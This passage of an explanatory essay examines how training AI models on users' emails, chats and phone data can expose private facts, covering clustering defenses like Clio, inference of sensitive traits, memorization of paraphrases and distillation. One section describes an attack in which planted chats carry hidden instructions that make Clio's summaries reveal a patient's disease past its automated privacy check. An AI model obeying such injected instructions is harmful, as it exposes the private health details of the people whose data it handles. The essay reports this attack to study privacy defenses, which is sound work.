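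The models arguably followed their instructions. Clio's instructions give names, locations and telephone numbers as examples of what to omit, but not diseases, and nobody is named in a summary containing the phrase "a patient with pneumonia". Annamalai and colleagues answer that Anthropic claims broader protection than those examples suggest. Either way, a company can't assume that a model told to omit identifying details will also omit an illness. Newer models might do better, especially with instructions that mention health.

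Identifiers in an unusual form can also end up in the summary. In a separate test, invented users asked for help building an app, gave the model an API key (a kind of password for software), and asked it to reproduce the key exactly. Clio's first stage, running on the same Claude model, copied the key into its summary in over half of the 100 chats, despite instructions to leave out private information.

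### Merging many people's conversations

Clio's later stages are meant to remove private information that the first stage misses. Tamkin and colleagues judged a mathematical privacy guarantee too difficult for free-form text, so they used several imperfect layers and measured how well they worked. In an analysis of 5,000 conversations, private information became rarer with each layer, and they found none in the final descriptions. These protections apply when Anthropic studies general usage, but it skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final check when it uses Clio to look for abuse. In that case, a few authorized staff can also trace the results to individual accounts.

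Merging conversations into a shared description protects people only if the description doesn't quote them. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, generated 3,000 conversations and gave each a 60% chance of containing canaries, such as invented email addresses, phone numbers and unusual phrases. Software sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Canaries appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them (96.2%).

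The risk to any one person was much smaller, since only 51 of the 1,835 planted canaries (2.8%) appeared. Who was exposed depended on which examples the software happened to quote.

Mehta then dropped every cluster with fewer than 25 conversations and masked anything in the descriptions that looked like an identifier. No canaries appeared in the remaining 32 clusters. This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the masking rules included patterns written to match the canaries, whereas the designers of a real filter don't know in advance what people's secrets look like. The test also counted only exact copies, so a description that paraphrased a secret would have passed.

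The result for quotation applies more directly to Google, which lists excerpts among its training material. An excerpt keeps any identifiers in the quoted words unless a scrubber removes them.

Annamalai and colleagues aimed their attack at all of these layers at once. They mixed their invented medical chats with 1,000 chats from WildChat. They assumed the attacker knows a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the disease. The attacker uses those facts to write chats containing hidden instructions. These chats are likely to land in the patient's cluster, where the instructions can take effect.

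The 65% success rate comes from a copy of Clio built on Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba. It is the share of patients for whom the attack produced an answer, and 98.4% of those answers were right. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had designed the instructions, the attack produced an answer for 17% of patients and was right every time. An educated guess without Clio's output would have been right for about 24% of the same patients.

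A much smaller share of patients was exposed when the pool of chats was larger. In a further test on Claude models, with an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share fell from 26% among 1,000 chats to 2% among 100,000. The answers were still always right, so exposure was no less certain for the patients affected.

The automated check at the end passed all 163 descriptions from which the attack had recovered a disease, across the four model families, and gave more than half of them its best rating. The explanations given with these ratings were that the descriptions contained no names or locations and that age and gender are common information. Like a scrubber, the check missed what ordinary facts reveal in combination.

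Anthropic commissioned an audit that used the results of real studies instead of planted chats. In those studies, described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three outside groups each used the system to study about 250,000 conversations, and saw only categories and percentages. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify someone from the results. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), they only linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description contained distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic doesn't count this as a breach, since it exposed no person or organization, but plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

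The audit assumed an outsider who works only from published results. Anthropic also considered people who plant conversations and judged the danger slight. These people would have to do so before the company publishes the dates of a study, without knowing what the researchers are asking. Their chats would then have to be selected at random from a very large volume of traffic and get past both the automated check and a human reviewer.

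Annamalai and colleagues object that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance. The main protection is then the difficulty of planting enough chats, potentially millions. Annamalai and colleagues say malicious actors already use Claude on that scale.

Anthropic has the stronger argument when the attacker is targeting one particular person. The attack fails unless the sample happens to include that person's chat, however many chats the attacker plants. An attacker who would accept anyone's secret has better odds, but Annamalai and colleagues haven't yet tested that kind of attack.

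Other companies reduce the risk by leaving less room for free text. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use scrubs each chat, sorts it under preset labels, and publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. Preset labels can't quote a user's message, but a rare enough label can still identify someone. Planted chats could also push a small group over the threshold, though nobody has demonstrated this on OpenAI's system.

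These defenses all rely on grouping many people together. If a description covers 50 people, a detail that is true of only one of them is unlikely to appear in it, and if it does, a reader may not know whom it concerns. The company can also discard any group that is too small. A summary of Joan's email has none of this protection because it is in effect a cluster of one, which Clio would drop at the third stage.

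Google could not simply merge its training records in the same way. To learn to answer Joan's question, a model needs examples in which an assistant finds one person's appointment and gives its date. The summary "Users check for medical appointments before they plan a trip" contains no appointment. A developer could still use it to decide what kind of inbox to invent, and then train the model on the invented appointments instead of Joan's.

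## What inferences reveal that the source never stated

Suppose Joan's brother Neil appears in three items in her Google account:

- a repeating calendar entry, "Drop Neil 6:30, collect 11", on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays
- a receipt for a men's sweatshirt with a zip along each sleeve
- a photo from a barbecue, in which Neil has gauze taped to his left arm

None of these mentions his health. But dialysis often takes about four hours, three times a week, and some patients wear zipped sleeves so that a nurse can reach the blood vessels in the arm. A model that has learned this from its training text could conclude that Neil is on dialysis.

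Some invented numbers show how quickly weak clues add up. Say that one person in a thousand is on dialysis, and that each item is 20 times as likely to turn up for a dialysis patient as for anyone else. If the clues are independent, their effects on the odds multiply:

odds after three clues = 1/999 × 20 × 20 × 20 ≈ 8 to 1

The first clue raises the probability from 0.1% to 2%, the second to 29% and the third to 89%.

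The knowledge that connects the clues comes from outside Joan's account. Writing the conclusion down makes it easy to find. A search of Joan's account for "dialysis" would miss all three items but find the sentence "Neil is on dialysis". The sentence also leaves out the one-in-nine chance that it is wrong.

### What models infer from public posts

*Beyond Memorization*, from ETH Zurich, was the first large study to show that language models can infer personal traits from ordinary writing. The researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and spent about 112 hours labeling the profiles by hand for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They kept the 1,066 labels they were fairly sure of and had nine models guess the same attributes.

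"Beyond Memorization" tested how well language models could infer personal attributes from people's Reddit comments. GPT-4 was the most accurate. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. First-guess accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. In one example, someone complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 inferred that they lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that maneuver. The researchers estimate that a model can make such inferences at a hundredth of the cost of a human reader.

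The 85.5% figure comes from forums the researchers chose, where people tend to give such details away, and covers only cases where a human reader had found an answer. It is therefore not the share of all Reddit users that GPT-4 could profile. Nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels were right. None of the eight attributes concerned health.

Later studies went from guessing traits to identifying people. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used models to pick out identifying traits in pseudonymous accounts, search for similar profiles and compare the best candidates. In their most successful test, the system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none at that precision.

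*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026) had AI agents investigate consenting volunteers using only sources anyone can query online. On intrusive questions about family, relationships and location, the agents matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth the cost. One agent worked out a man's home address from his family's email domain, which abbreviated the street name and house number. One dossier put the dates of a volunteer's current and former relationships side by side, and the overlap revealed an affair.

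People are bad at predicting these inferences. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 people in the United States what a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did only a little better than chance. Joan could therefore read her calendar before connecting it and still not notice what it reveals about Neil.

### What a phone reveals

*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about private data. The researchers built Priva-See, an app that imitates what an advertising company could do with the permissions people routinely give to phone apps, and 465 adults in the United States ran it on their own phones.

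Priva-See collected up to 5,000 calendar events and reminders, up to 5,000 contacts, the phone's current location and ten photos. It favored photos likely to be revealing, such as screenshots and anything in a folder with a name like "private" or "secret". Two of Meta's open Llama models then generated guesses about sensitive traits, and a further step selected the five inferences about each person that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate.

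Of the resulting inferences, 24.7% concerned location, 17.4% finances, 11.3% relationships, 8.5% medical conditions, 4.5% religion, 2.6% mental health, 2.4% politics and 1.4% sexual orientation. Participants confirmed these examples:

| Inference | Evidence the model cited |
|---|---|
| The user takes Concerta for ADHD | A calendar event called "Happy 2 Months on Concerta" |
| The user or someone close to them has rheumatoid arthritis | "Rheumatoid Center" among the organizations in their contacts |
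| The user may rely on credit | Calendar reminders about installment payments |
| The user or someone close to them has a child with special needs | Contacts for a speech therapist and a physical therapist |

Some of these are barely inferences. The conclusion is almost explicit in the Concerta event, and in another case the model copied a policy number from a photo of an insurance card. The contacts are closer to Neil's case, because an address book entry doesn't show why it is there.

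Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate, and 30.9% as somewhat or extremely inaccurate. They rated the rest as neither. The wording made some inferences easier to get right, since 23.9% were about "you or someone close to you". But Radway and colleagues limited the computing time to three minutes per person, and they expect a large company with more data and better models to make more accurate inferences.

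The survey asked how comfortable people were with each inference, not whether they found it invasive. Participants were somewhat or very comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences, but with only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. When an accurate inference bothered them, it was usually because the subject was sensitive. After seeing their results, participants were less willing to share all four kinds of data with a social media app, especially photos, and 52% said they would change how they grant permissions.

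Some inferences were also about people who had never installed the app. Family members or partners appeared in 9.6% of the inferences and children in 2.2%, not counting the many that didn't specify whom they were about. Priva-See used a calendar entry with a name and the word "Ultrasound" to infer that a participant's sister-in-law was pregnant, and a series of oncology and cardiology appointments to infer that a participant's relative had cancer. Calendars and address books are largely records of other people, so an assistant that reads them will pick up information about those people even if that isn't its purpose.

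### When the inference is wrong

Participants' explanations suggest a few common causes. A third of the errors were wrong assumptions about income, such as that people earn what their neighbors earn. Another 18.7% got the timing wrong, often because something was no longer true. In 11.9%, the model attributed a correct fact to the wrong person. It suggested that one participant owned or rode a horse, but the person next to the horse in the photos was the participant's daughter. Google's example of the parent who seems to love golf is the same mistake. So is concluding that Joan has kidney disease if the clinic is only assessing her as a donor for Neil.

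Inferences from chat histories cause similar problems. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their chats. About a tenth were both inaccurate and uncomfortable to the user. In one case, the model treated a detail from a job description the user had pasted in as a fact about the user.

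Neither study trained a model on the mistakes, so we have to predict the effect from how training works. Training makes a model more likely to produce whatever a record contains, true or false. A model that memorizes a false statement about Joan can repeat it as fluently as a true one.

Unrelated errors about different people should otherwise do little damage, because they pull the weights in different directions. Errors that follow a pattern are worse. Imagine training records on 1,000 parents with albums full of golf photos. An earlier model labeled 900 of them golf lovers, but only 600 really are. If the new model gives "loves golf" a probability *p*, its average loss on these labels is

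−0.9 ln *p* − 0.1 ln(1 − *p*)

This is lowest when *p* is 0.9. The new model therefore learns to be 90% sure of something that is true 60% of the time, and adding more records with the same bias won't correct it.

Training on corrections from users could push *p* back toward the truth. Woodward invites people to tell Gemini when it is wrong or to give the response a thumbs down. But Joan can only correct what she sees, and a wrong guess may be in a summary or a reasoning trace without ever appearing in the answer. People may also leave flattering mistakes uncorrected. One Priva-See participant was happy that the model had overrated their career. The remaining errors would then tend to flatter users.

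### Whether blocking sensitive inferences works

A defender of derived data could reply that most inferences are too dull to worry about. The people in the ChatGPT study would largely agree. They rated their comfort at 4.0 out of 5 on average and were more curious than upset when they saw the inferences. ChatGPT's stored memories also seem to reflect what people tell it fairly closely. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 users and found that 84% were directly grounded in what the user had said, although 52% contained psychological insights about the user.

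Despite these averages, 14 of the 18 ChatGPT users were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Average comfort was also higher when the AI company used the inferences to improve conversations (3.75) than when advertisers used them to choose ads (2.58).

A company could keep the mundane inferences and block the sensitive ones. Google describes this as a goal, saying that Gemini "aims to avoid" proactive assumptions about matters such as health. Early evidence suggested that blocking worked poorly. In *Beyond Memorization*, models from different companies refused between 0% and 10.7% of requests to profile someone. After a commercial tool removed the places, names, dates and similar details it could detect, GPT-4 still inferred location with about 55% accuracy, down from about 86%.

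Newer models follow privacy instructions much better, but their replies still hint at private information. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the stored memories of invented users, including records that pointed to one sensitive trait, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. Each model then answered a routine message for the user, such as one about a hotel booking, which it could handle properly without revealing the trait. Another model read only the reply and offered up to three guesses about the user.

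The researchers ran the test with and without an instruction not to overshare sensitive information:

| Model | Reply names the trait: without → with instruction | Reader can guess the trait: without → with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% → 0.0% | 40.8% → 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% → 0.9% | 26.1% → 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% → 0.0% | 19.4% → 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% → 2.9% | 55.7% → 27.4% |
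| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% → 14.7% | 61.3% → 37.4% |

The figures for guessing exclude what the reader would have guessed from replies written without the sensitive records. They still overstate how often a single reply leaks a trait, because the researchers sampled five replies per case and counted a leak if any one of them revealed it.

The hints usually came from models trying to be helpful. A reply might include a request for a low-salt meal, which suggests high blood pressure, or for a fridge to store medication. Deleting the condition's name from the stored records made almost no difference. With the privacy instruction on, the reader's first guess about GPT-6.1 Sol's user was right in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% when the records could name the condition.

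Huang and colleagues tested a general instruction on messages to outsiders, not Google's own guardrail in the Gemini app. Their results still matter for training, because a company that trains on replies also trains on the hints in them. A filter that looks for the word "diabetes" would miss a request for a fridge, even though the request can hint at the condition.

One remedy they suggest is to withhold, before the model starts to write, any sensitive memories the task doesn't need. That could keep Neil's dialysis out of an answer about Joan's trip to Denver, but not her kidney clinic appointment, because she asked about it.

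## What a model memorizes from rewritten text

Suppose a summary of Joan's clinic email gets past the filter and into a training set, while the email itself stays out. The new model is never trained on the clinic's wording. How much that protects Joan's privacy depends on whether a model memorizes the words of a text or the facts in it.

### Remembering words and remembering facts

*Verbatim memorization* means that a model can reproduce a training text word for word. Researchers usually test for it by giving the model the beginning of a text and checking whether its continuation matches the original exactly. *Semantic memorization* means that the model has retained a fact and can state it in other words. Researchers test for this by asking the model a question, such as "Which clinic does Joan Pruitt attend?"

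Rewriting mainly prevents verbatim memorization of the original text. A model trained only on the summary is very unlikely to recite "Dr. Bassett is away on Tuesday, March 9", because that sentence wasn't in its training data. But the summary still links Joan to a kidney clinic and to March 18, and training on it makes the model more likely to reproduce those links.

A model can leak content without copying it word for word. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that stopped a model from outputting exact copies of its training text. They could still extract memorized information by slightly changing the style of the prompt, and sometimes without changing it.

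*Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy* fine-tuned models on invented biographies, trained them to chat, and then tried to get the personal details out in conversation. Models that were better at reciting the biographies did not necessarily leak more. A smaller model could leak more than a larger one if it was better at using what it had learned.

A company that tests only for exact copies will miss much of what a model has memorized. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, estimate that the usual extraction tests leave around 90% of partially memorized training data unexplored, including texts whose tokens a model may have retained almost in full.

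### Repetition, model size and near-copies

Models memorize a text more readily if they see it more often. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) found that texts inserted into the continued training of some open models needed a fair amount of repetition before the models could recite them.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in *Hubble*, training models from scratch on ordinary web text with book passages, biographies, chats and test questions inserted up to 256 times each. Models with 8 billion weights memorized the inserted texts after fewer repetitions than models with 1 billion. Repetition had less effect when the rest of the training data was larger, because the inserted texts made up a smaller share of the total.

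Memorization also depended on when the texts appeared in training. The finished model had forgotten texts that appeared only in the first quarter, but it memorized texts that appeared only in the last quarter better than those spread throughout.

This is discouraging for anyone whose data a company uses in fine-tuning, because fine-tuning comes last and uses a small dataset. The comparison is loose, though, since Wei and colleagues varied the timing only within pre-training.

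Joan's appointment may also enter the training set several times, in different words each time. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such near-copies add. They planted canaries of 100 tokens in the training data of four small open models, along with altered versions of each canary. They then worked out how many exact copies would have made the model equally familiar with the original:

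| Altered version | Value, where an exact copy counts as 1 |
|---|---|
| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50% of tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by another language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

At 0.34, the top of the range for paraphrases, one summary of Joan's appointment and five rewordings would count as much as 1 + 5 × 0.34 = 2.7 identical summaries.

Paraphrases that kept more of the original wording added more to memorization. GPT-4o's added the most and kept about 73 of the original's 100 tokens on average, while Llama's added the least and kept about 37. Shilov and colleagues conclude that the models mostly memorized shared words rather than shared meaning. Their university, Imperial College London, wrote in its announcement, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), that reworded text "can contribute nearly as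 much to memorisation as exact copies". That claim is therefore a little too strong, though it is closer to the truth for light edits than for paraphrases.

The experiment measured how familiar each model was with the original wording, and paraphrasing should reduce that familiarity almost by definition. The low values for paraphrases may therefore not be good news for Joan, because the models might still have learned whatever the paraphrases had in common. Shilov and colleagues also caution that larger models, trained from scratch, may retain more of the meaning.

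Developers often remove repeated text before training, but a common method deletes only exact repeats of at least 50 tokens. The summary of Joan's email is shorter than that, so this method would miss even identical copies of it.

### Biographies in many wordings

Wei and colleagues tested whether models learn facts from paraphrases. They wrote biographies of invented people, such as Dora Sloan, who was born in Phoenix on May 15, 1968 and dives competitively. Each biography had nine details, including a nationality, a university, an email address and a long random identifier. For the main models, they repeated each biography word for word. For two further models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a new paraphrase for every repetition, and a program rejected any paraphrase that left out a detail.

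They then simulated attackers who knew different amounts about the person. An attacker who had the whole biography except one detail could ask the model to pick that detail from a list of candidates. This worked 100% of the time on the 8-billion-weight model trained on identical copies and 89% of the time on the one trained on paraphrases.

The result changed when the attacker had only a name. This attack was less accurate overall, but it worked better on the 8-billion-weight model trained on paraphrases than on the one trained on identical copies, at least for biographies that appeared many times.

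This is likely because varied wording changes which cues a model can use. If every copy has "Dora is an alumni of" in the same place, the model can predict the university from the sentences just before it. When the wording and order keep changing, Dora's name is the most reliable cue, so training strengthens its link to the university. Wei and colleagues similarly suggest that paraphrases produce a stronger "semantic memory".

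The finding depended on the model's size and the form of the attack, and nobody could get the 1-billion-weight paraphrase model to write out the personal details unaided. The paraphrases also kept every fact, whereas a summary of an email drops many of them. The experiment shows what happens to facts that survive rewriting but doesn't measure how many survive.

Facts from paraphrases did not always transfer, either. Wei and colleagues also inserted questions and correct answers from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into the training data. Models trained on paraphrased questions did no better than chance on the originals.

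Names may explain the difference. Every paraphrase of Dora's biography contained her name and the exact details, but a paraphrased exam question needn't share any distinctive word with the original. If so, an email summary is more like the biography, because it usually has to include whose appointment it is, or at least which clinic it is at, to be useful.

### Rewriting invented medical records

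The closest public experiment to a company's choice between raw and rewritten data is in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI. They generated 5,000 invented patient records, each with a name, address, social security number, list of health problems and list of medications. They then added 100 canaries, which were similar records ending with a made-up medication such as "Mabsartinib". Twenty of the canaries appeared once each, and those in the other four groups appeared 4, 16, 32 or 64 times each.

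Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-4B-Base from Alibaba and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They compared these methods, with the untrained models as a baseline:

- **Direct fine-tuning** used the records as they were.
- **PII scrubbing** ran the records through OpenAI's Privacy Filter first.
- **Rewriting** had a model paraphrase each record while keeping every medical fact.
- **Privacy-aware rewriting** told the model to replace any detail rare enough to identify the patient with a plausible invented one.
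- **Goldfish** left about a quarter of the tokens out of the loss, always the same ones for the same text.
- **DP-SGD** limited each record's influence on the weights and added noise, which gives a mathematical guarantee.

They measured leakage in two ways. For *verbatim perplexity*, they gave the model the original record up to the invented medication and measured how much the name surprised it. For *semantic perplexity*, they asked a question such as "Which medication starting with 'M' was prescribed to Royce851 Keeling91?" (The software that generates the records puts numbers in the names.)

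Perplexity is an average per token, so modest differences in it can hide enormous differences in risk. If a medication's name has *n* tokens, the probability that the model writes all of it is

probability = perplexity^(−*n*)

For a five-token name, a perplexity of 2 means a probability of about 3%, while a perplexity of 100 means one in ten billion.

Zhao and colleagues also compared each planted name with 6,300 invented names that they had not planted. A model that had learned nothing should almost never rank the planted name first. The table gives the share of the 100 canaries for which it did:

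| Method | Qwen3.5-4B-Base | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 0% |
| Direct fine-tuning | 86% | 73% |
| PII scrubbing | 87% | 68% |
| Goldfish | 53% | 37% |
| Rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 30% | 7% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 24% | 6% |
| Rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 5% | 1% |
| DP-SGD | 0% | 0% |

Scrubbing hardly helped. The filter removed names and addresses but left the planted secret in every record, because a medication isn't an identifier. After direct fine-tuning, Qwen wrote the right medication 16% of the time if it had appeared in one record and 99% if it had appeared in 64. With scrubbing, the figures were 7% and 94%. The larger model, gpt-oss-20b, memorized less. It wrote a medication from a single record about once in 37,000 attempts, and one from 64 records 69% of the time. Size alone therefore doesn't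 predict how much a model will memorize, at least across model families.

The test is somewhat harsh on scrubbing because it gives the attacker the original record, including the patient's name, while the model trained on a version without names. Someone without the record might learn that a patient takes Mabsartinib, but not which patient. The question about Royce Keeling may not show whether the model linked the medication to him, because it includes the medication's first letter. Only about four of the hundred medications would start with any given letter, so a model that had memorized only the medications could often guess the right one. Still, an insurer or a relative who knows most of a person's history could use a model like this to fill in the rest.

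Even plain rewriting reduced leakage a lot, although the instructions were to keep every medical fact. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the paraphrase keeps Royce Keeling's name, date of birth, address and medication. The model could still learn such facts, but it was much less likely to produce them when given the original record. Part of the improvement may come from the test, because the prompt used a different layout from the training text. The results from *Hubble* are a reason to think the model may still have learned the facts.

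Privacy-aware rewriting instead protects people by changing the facts. In the same example, Royce Keeling of Bedford becomes Avery Morgan of Lowell, with a new date of birth, and the Mabsartinib becomes imatinib. No attack on the model can recover a medication that was never in its training data. For Joan, the equivalent might be "Carol Dunn's kidney clinic appointment has moved from June 7 to June 15." A model can learn to find a rescheduled appointment as well from this sentence as from the true version.

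This supports Google's claim that a model can learn the skill without learning the facts, if the company changes the facts first. Google says it takes steps to "filter or obfuscate" personal data, wording that could include this kind of rewriting but doesn't commit Google to it.

Models trained on privacy-aware rewrites predicted unseen records and medications nearly as well as models trained on the originals, and generally better than models trained on plain rewrites. But the invented details can be wrong. For example, imatinib is a cancer drug, but Avery Morgan has high blood pressure and tooth decay. Such errors are harmless in a test, but not in a model that doctors will use.

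Privacy-aware rewriting also depends on the rewriter noticing every distinctive detail every time. GPT-5.5 was much better at this than the small Qwen model, and later versions of GPT-5 were better than earlier ones. Asking a rewriter to reason for longer did not reliably help. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, most canaries were as safe as if the model had never trained on them, but a few got through. In 0.5% of attempts, Qwen produced one of the medications that had appeared 16 times. The next most exposed medication in that group was hundreds of millions of times less likely to appear.

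Repetition makes occasional misses more serious because the rewriter handled each copy separately. If it overlooks a secret 2% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the probability that the secret survives in at least one of 64 copies is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. Joan's appointment won't appear 64 times, but even five summaries would raise the risk from 2% to nearly 10%.

Zhao and colleagues also tried summarizing each record and then expanding the summary back into a full record, to keep the format the same. This gave no consistent privacy gain over privacy-aware rewriting alone, and the resulting models were about as capable or slightly less so. The small Qwen model did this poorly. For example, it turned the record of a 29-year-old heart patient into one that listed "menopausal lung cancer" and jury duty among the patient's problems.

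In the worked example from GPT-5.5, the summary left out the invented medication, which was one of more than 20 in the record and not an important one. Joan's summary is less likely to leave out her secret, because the kidney clinic is the reason Gemini retrieved the email.

Training once on each of five different rewrites of a record had no clear benefit over training five times on one rewrite. A model that compared the rewrites with the originals could predict fairly well which datasets would leak more, so a company could screen its training data before using it. The model's privacy scores had a correlation of 0.89 with verbatim perplexity and also tracked semantic perplexity. However, verbatim and semantic leakage did not always go together. Among the methods with a verbatim perplexity below 100, where the danger is greatest, the two perplexities were only weakly correlated for Qwen (0.39)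 and almost uncorrelated for gpt-oss-20b (0.05).

The setup differs from real use in several ways. Copies of the canaries made up 2,340 of the 7,340 training records, almost a third, which is a far larger share than any one detail would have in a company's dataset. Each secret was a made-up word, unlike most private facts. The privacy-aware instruction told the rewriter to leave common medical information unchanged, so high blood pressure stayed in Avery Morgan's record, and kidney disease would probably stay in Joan's. Changing Joan's name and dates protects her only if nothing else in the text identifies her.

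### Learning from another model's output

A company can also train a new model, the student, to imitate an older one, the teacher. This is called *distillation*. In soft distillation, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. In hard distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher has written. If the teacher has memorized Joan's appointment, the student may memorize it too.

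Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, found that little of this memory passes from teacher to student. They fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion weights on a million passages of web text, then used soft distillation to train a student with 1.4 billion weights on the same passages. For comparison, they fine-tuned another small model in the ordinary way. They counted a passage as memorized if a model, given 50 tokens, wrote the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorized 0.33% of the passages, the ordinary small model 0.17% and the student 0.07%.

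Much of what the student memorized was easy, predictable text that small models tend to memorize anyway. To see what it had inherited, Borkar and colleagues looked at the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorized and the ordinary small model had not. The student had memorized 18 of them, or 0.9%. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 2%.)

They suggest that soft distillation helps because the student learns to match a whole set of probabilities for the next word, so its predictions can stay uncertain. Ordinary training pushes a small model to give the exact next word a high probability, even in passages where it can do that only by memorizing.

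*Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports more leakage. The researchers trained teacher models on one half of a dataset of instructions and answers and student models on the other, so anything the students revealed about the teachers' half must have come through the teachers. Tests of whether a record had been in the teacher's data still worked on the students, scoring up to 0.83, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

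Zhang and colleagues also report that students memorized 11.35% of the same samples as their teachers. This is the share of samples for which student and teacher had retained the same number of tokens, not the share of records that students could reproduce in full, so it is not directly comparable to the 0.9% figure.

These results can be reconciled, because a student model can carry statistical traces of a record without being able to reproduce it. In their main test, Borkar and colleagues counted only exact runs of 50 tokens, and their inheritance figure excluded anything an ordinary small model would have memorized. Zhang and colleagues looked for much fainter traces. Their teacher models had also trained on only 5,500 records, and it was very easy to tell whether a given record was among them, so there was more to pass on.

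Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) show in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* that a student model can learn facts it never saw from a teacher model that memorized them. They trained small neural networks as teachers to memorize random labels, which follow no pattern, and then trained students on the teachers' probabilities for only some of the items. The students did better than chance on the remaining items, and in some cases got every one right. With enough of the teacher's probabilities, a student could reconstruct the teacher's whole function, including the memorized labels.

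In Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments, raising the temperature, a setting that smooths the teacher's probabilities, increased this leakage. Borkar and colleagues found that a higher temperature reduced memorization. The size of the student may explain the difference. Borkar and colleagues' student was about one-ninth the size of its teacher and had little capacity to store details, whereas Behrens and Zdeborová's students could often match the teacher completely. Leakage is therefore less of a worry when a small student learns from a large model.

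Training on an assistant's summaries and answers is closest to hard distillation, where the evidence is less favorable. Borkar and colleagues found that the hard-distilled student memorized no more overall than the soft-distilled one, but it inherited 50 passages that only the teacher had memorized, while the soft-distilled student inherited 18. Zhang and colleagues found that students trained on text the teacher generated were among the most exposed. They point out that a teacher's output can contain sentences from its private training data, which the student then trains on directly.

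Gemini can write about Joan's appointment without having memorized it, because her email is in the context window. Its answer includes the clinic and the date, so a student model that trains on the answer has both in its training data. The low rates of inheritance in distillation apply to what a model has stored in its weights, so they are weak evidence of how often a student inherits facts that the teacher has just read.

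### Facts that no single record states

So far, the training text has contained the fact at risk. But none of the three items in Joan's account mentioned Neil's dialysis, and a company might train on a separate summary of each item without writing the conclusion down. A model could in principle infer it during training.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, showed that a model can infer a fact that no single training example states. They fine-tuned models on the distances between named cities and a city known only by a code number. No training example identified that city, but the model could afterwards say that it was Paris and answer questions about it, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns.

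*The Two-Hop Curse*, a follow-up by Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), found that models could not combine two invented facts learned from separate documents to answer a question unless they wrote out the steps. A model that learned from one record that Joan's brother is Neil, and from another that Neil is on dialysis, might fail to say straight away whether Joan's brother is on dialysis. This offers little protection because current assistants routinely write out their reasoning.

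*Hubble* includes a test that is closer to personal data. Wei and colleagues added chats by invented users to the training data. Each chat was written to fit a short description of a person, such as a dancer who hates country music, but the descriptions were not in the training data. The models memorized the chats but learned much less about the people in them. Given a username, they did little better than chance at picking the right description from ten. Given a description, they picked the right username from ten at most 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and that result was for chats that appeared 64 times.

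Training on inferences removes this difficulty, because an earlier model has already connected a calendar entry, a sweatshirt and a photo and written "Neil is on dialysis". The evidence from the biographies suggests that models learn plain statements linking a name to a fact best, even when the wording varies.

These experiments used invented patients, invented biographies, web text and random labels, so the researchers knew exactly what each model had seen. None of them trained a model on inferences an assistant had drawn about real users. A company could run a more direct test without exposing anyone by inventing users and their inboxes, passing that data through its real pipeline of retrieval, summaries and filters, and then asking the finished model about those users by name.

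## Whether anyone can detect that a person's data was used

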